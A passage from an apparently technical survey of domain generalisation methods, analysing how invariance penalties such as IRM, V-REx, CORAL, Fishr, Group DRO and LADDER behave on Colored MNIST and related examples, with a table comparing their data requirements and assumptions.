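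*Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* replaces the single last layer with a probability distribution over last layers. It estimates one distribution from the pooled data and one from each domain, then penalises how much better each domain's own distribution fits that domain than the pooled one does. A distribution is less likely than a single last layer to fit all the examples by luck. The method outperformed earlier versions of IRM on four data sets. However, the distribution covers only the last layer. If the representation has memorised the labels, the same last layers work in every domain and the penalty can still vanish.

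Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, limit the number of features instead. They prove that a linear model with more features than training examples can reach zero loss and zero penalty by using all its features, however many domains there are. If the spurious and random features alone outnumber the examples, the model can reach zero on both without using any invariant feature. On Colored MNIST, IRM's test accuracy fell as the hidden layers grew beyond 160 units, while ERM's rose.

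Their method allows at most K features at any time during training. Removing features only after training would be riskier, because by then the network may have stopped using the invariant ones. They applied the limit to both IRMv1 and V-REx and reported gains of up to 29% over earlier methods. Users still have to choose K. The supporting theory has also needed correction, and *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity* gives what it describes as the first correct finite-sample analysis of the method.

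A newer proposal accepts interpolation and changes the target. *Correcting Overparameterization Effects in Fair Empirical Risk Minimization* shows that requiring equality between groups on the training data fails in large models. It recommends overcompensating, so that the training gap between groups is slightly reversed, and gives a way to estimate by how much. The analogous change to V-REx would be to aim for a particular difference between the training risks instead of zero, but the result concerns fairness constraints and nobody has shown that it carries over.

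### Matching covariances and gradient variances

CORAL and Fishr both fit the common form without any adjustment. With two domains A and B, and C for the covariance matrix of the features in a domain, CORAL's penalty is

‖C_A − C_B‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices. *Deep CORAL* (2016) defined it for a labelled source domain and an unlabelled target domain, and domain generalisation applies it to pairs of training domains. The original version also divides by 4d², where d is the number of features. With 2,048 features, that changes the appropriate λ by a factor of about 17 million.

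CORAL's penalty ignores the labels, so it can favour colour over shape, as it does in the two-bit version of Colored MNIST. Let the representation be (c₁x₁, c₂x₂), where x₁ is shape and x₂ is colour. Each bit has the same variance in both training domains, but their covariance is 0.3 in one and 0.4 in the other. The penalty is therefore 0.02·c₁²c₂², which is zero if the representation drops either bit. Dropping shape leaves a lower training loss than dropping colour (0.423 against 0.562), so with a very large λ and a representation of fixed scale, CORAL selects colour. The penalty can still be nonzero when the training loss is zero, because features can vary differently between domains even if every prediction is correct.

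*Fishr* matches gradients instead. For each training example, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights. If vₑ lists the variance of each component of this gradient in domain e, and v̄ is the average of these lists over domains, the penalty is

(1/m) Σₑ ‖vₑ − v̄‖².

The gradients depend on the labels, so Fishr can detect that colour's relation to the label changes. Fishr is also closely related to V-REx. The paper proves that the part of the penalty for the last layer's constant term compares the domains' mean squared errors. In the two-bit problem, this part is zero for shape alone and 0.0012 for colour alone. In the regression with two noise levels, it fails just as V-REx does, with a value of 400 for the cause x₁ and zero for the effect x₂. It also disappears under interpolation, and faster than the V-REx penalty, because it squares differences between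 variances that are shrinking.

The benchmark results match this analysis. With settings chosen on the test domain, CORAL scored 58.6% on DomainBed's Colored MNIST, barely above ERM's 57.8%, while Fishr scored 68.8%. Fishr also beat ERM on all five real-image datasets, but by only 0.2 to 1.8 points. With Colored MNIST excluded, Fishr averaged 71.1%, CORAL 71.0% and ERM 70.5%.

In *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024) divide the gap between training and test risk into two parts, and prove that matching gradients helps to control the first and matching representations the second. Neither is sufficient alone, so their method does both. The guarantee for representations weakens as label noise grows, because the bound on the probability of a gap larger than ε contains the term 2L*/ε, where L* is the lowest average risk that any classifier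 can reach. If colour averages out over all possible domains, Colored MNIST has an L* of 0.25. The term then exceeds 1 for every ε below 0.5, which makes the bound uninformative because a probability can never exceed 1.

### Methods that fit after some stretching

Group DRO, which minimises the worst loss over a set of groups, is the MM-REx objective with λ fixed at 1. Its algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high losses.

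How the groups are defined matters more than the formula. Group DRO selects the colour rule when the groups are the two training domains of Colored MNIST, but it selects the shape rule when the groups are defined by label and colour. With the second grouping, the colour rule is wrong on every example in the groups where colour contradicts the label, while the shape rule is wrong on 25% of each group. Defining the groups this way requires knowing beforehand that colour is the spurious feature.

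In 2020, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues recast IRM as a game, which has no penalty weight λ and no single objective that all the domains minimise. Each training domain has its own classifier, and the model's prediction is the average of their outputs. Each classifier is adjusted to lower the risk in its own domain while the others stay fixed. Training aims for an equilibrium, where changing any one classifier alone would not lower the risk in its domain. If the classifiers are unrestricted, the averaged classifier is then optimal in every domain, as IRM requires.

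In the regression example, if the representation contains both x₁ and x₂, the optimal weight on x₂ is 0.91 in one domain and 0.95 in the other. The game then has no equilibrium, because each domain can always move the classifiers' average back to its own optimum. Limiting the size of the classifiers' weights creates an equilibrium, but one with a weight of 0.91 on x₂. The game reaches the causal predictor only if something else has already removed x₂ from the representation.

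Quantile risk minimisation, which Eastwood, Robey and colleagues proposed in 2022, treats domains as random draws and minimises the risk that a new domain will stay below with probability q. If the risks follow a normal distribution, that quantity is

average risk + λ · (standard deviation of the risks), where λ is the q-quantile of the standard normal distribution.

This gives λ a meaning that a practitioner can reason about. A q of 90% corresponds to λ = 1.28. On the two-bit problem, shape starts to outweigh colour at λ = 2, or a q of 97.7%, so a user who set q to 95% would still get a model that relies more on colour than on shape. Removing colour completely takes λ = 7, where q is within about 10⁻¹² of 1. The probabilities are also unreliable with two training domains, since two risks provide very little information about the tail of a distribution.

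Constrained methods adjust λ during training to keep the penalty within a limit ε. For convex problems, the result usually minimises the penalised objective at the final λ, so the two approaches differ little. For networks, a constraint can in principle select models that no fixed λ would, such as the compromise predictor in the earlier discussion of PAIR. But an adaptive λ worsens the problem that interpolation causes for penalties based on errors, because as the network memorises its training data, the penalty drops below ε and the rule lowers λ towards zero.

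### Changing the data or the trained model

Data balancing changes the training examples rather than the objective. In the two-bit problem, colour agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled training data. If we keep all of the 15% where they disagree and an equally large random sample of the 85%, colour no longer predicts the label. ERM then learns shape alone and reaches 75% accuracy in the test domain, without any λ. IRMv1 and V-REx reach exactly this predictor only as λ goes to infinity. Balancing discards 70% of the data, however, and again requires knowing the spurious feature in advance.

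Balancing groups by discarding examples can't be written as a weighted average risk, because discarding and reweighting have different effects in a large network. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that giving more weight to the rare groups fails in models that fit all their training data, while discarding examples from the common groups works. Increasing the weight on a loss of zero has no effect, whereas discarding examples changes what the network has to fit. According to *How Does Overparametrization Affect Performance on Minority Groups?*, ERM on data with equal group sizes matches the worst-group accuracy of the best methods.

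Data augmentation also changes the examples. Recolouring the digits at random would make colour useless as a clue without discarding any images, but the experimenter has to know which changes preserve the label. Weight averaging, as in SWAD, instead changes the final model, which then depends on the path of training and need not minimise any objective used in the run.

Last-layer retraining first learns a representation, then fits a new last layer to it, usually on different data. Wald and colleagues' remedy follows the same two steps, with an invariance constraint in the second. So one of the best-supported ways to make an invariance condition work in large models is to train in two steps instead of minimising a single objective over the whole network.

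### Reweighting when the rule itself changes

All the domain-comparing penalties assume that one prediction rule works in every domain. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, the same features cause the label in every domain, but how they determine it can vary. The paper calls the remaining features style, which might include the habitat in a camera-trap picture. Style can indicate which training domains a new domain resembles.

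Their method, LADDER, has four steps:

1. Train one encoder for the causal features and another for style, then freeze both.
2. Fit a separate classifier on the causal features of each training domain.
3. Collect unlabelled inputs from the new domain and measure how far their distribution of style is from that of each training domain.
4. Average the logits of the classifiers from the K nearest domains, with larger weights for closer ones.

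Jiang and colleagues prove that a single rule shared by all domains has positive excess risk when the true rules differ. Giving a pooled linear predictor access to style does not solve this, because style can then shift the predictor's output but cannot change the weight on each causal feature. They report gains in overall and group-averaged accuracy on satellite and camera-trap images.

The guarantee depends on the assumption that domains with similar style have similar rules, and on having many domains. One term in the error bound is (K/E)^(1/d), where E is the number of training domains and d is the number of dimensions along which style distributions vary. If d is 5 and K stays fixed, halving this term takes 32 times as many domains. LADDER also uses inputs from the new domain, which domain generalisation in the strict sense rules out. It would not help with the reversed colours of Colored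 MNIST, because its weights are never negative, so its average of two classifiers that both rely on colour also relies on colour.

Unlike IRM and V-REx, LADDER assumes that the prediction rule changes across domains. It still uses the same form of objective, training its encoders by minimising an average classification loss plus four weighted terms. One term removes information about the domain from the causal features, and another can be an information bottleneck.

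### What the shared form is good for

*Fishr* describes most recent methods as differing only in the statistic that they match across domains. This shared form makes experiments easy to set up. For Colored MNIST, *Fishr* used the original IRM code, including the schedule for λ, and changed only the penalty. Fishr reached 71.2%, V-REx 67.2% and IRMv1 65.6%. The shared form also lets one remedy work for several penalties, as the limit on features did for IRMv1 and V-REx. Sener and Koltun's algorithm likewise worked with both CORAL and V-REx.

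Comparing penalties with everything else held fixed, including λ, is fair only if the penalties have similar sizes. On the two-bit problem, the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties for the colour predictor happen to be equal, so a λ that suits one is reasonable for the other. If SD replaced them in the same code, a λ of 91,257 would shrink every logit in that problem to less than 0.00001. Giving each method the same search budget, as DomainBed does, is fairer, provided each method has its own range of λ.

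Writing the methods in one form also leaves out most of what someone would need to know to choose between them:

| Method | What it needs besides labelled inputs | What it assumes about new domains | Still compares domains at zero training loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | Domain labels | The same classifier stays optimal | No |
| V-REx | Domain labels | Risks differ in the same ways as in training, perhaps by more | No |
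| Fishr | Domain labels | Gradients vary equally in each domain | No |
| CORAL | Domain labels | Features have the same covariance | Yes |
| SD | Nothing | The spurious feature is influential because of its scale | Never compares them |
| Group DRO | Group labels | New data are a mixture of the known groups | No |
| Data balancing | Labels for the spurious feature | The invariant feature keeps its relation to the label | Never compares them |
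| LADDER | Domain labels and unlabelled test inputs | Similar style means a similar rule | Yes, through style |

The second column can settle the choice of method before any experiment. A hospital whose pooled records don't show their source can use SD but not V-REx. If the hospital knows that a certain mark on the scans is misleading, balancing the data is simpler than using any of the penalties. The third column matters just as much, because tuning cannot make V-REx find the causal predictor in the regression with two noise levels.

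Even a fully specified objective may not determine what a network learns. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) analysed IRMv1 with a heavy penalty in a simplified network. Trained from scratch, the network learned neither invariant nor spurious features, and adding more training domains did not help. After enough ERM pretraining, the same penalty strengthened the invariant features and suppressed the spurious ones. The two cases can have the same data, penalty and λ, and differ only in their starting point. SD's success on Colored MNIST also appears to come from the course of training. For these methods, the number of ERM steps before the penalty starts is as much a part of the method as the penalty, and a comparison that uses one schedule for all of them partly measures which method the schedule suits.
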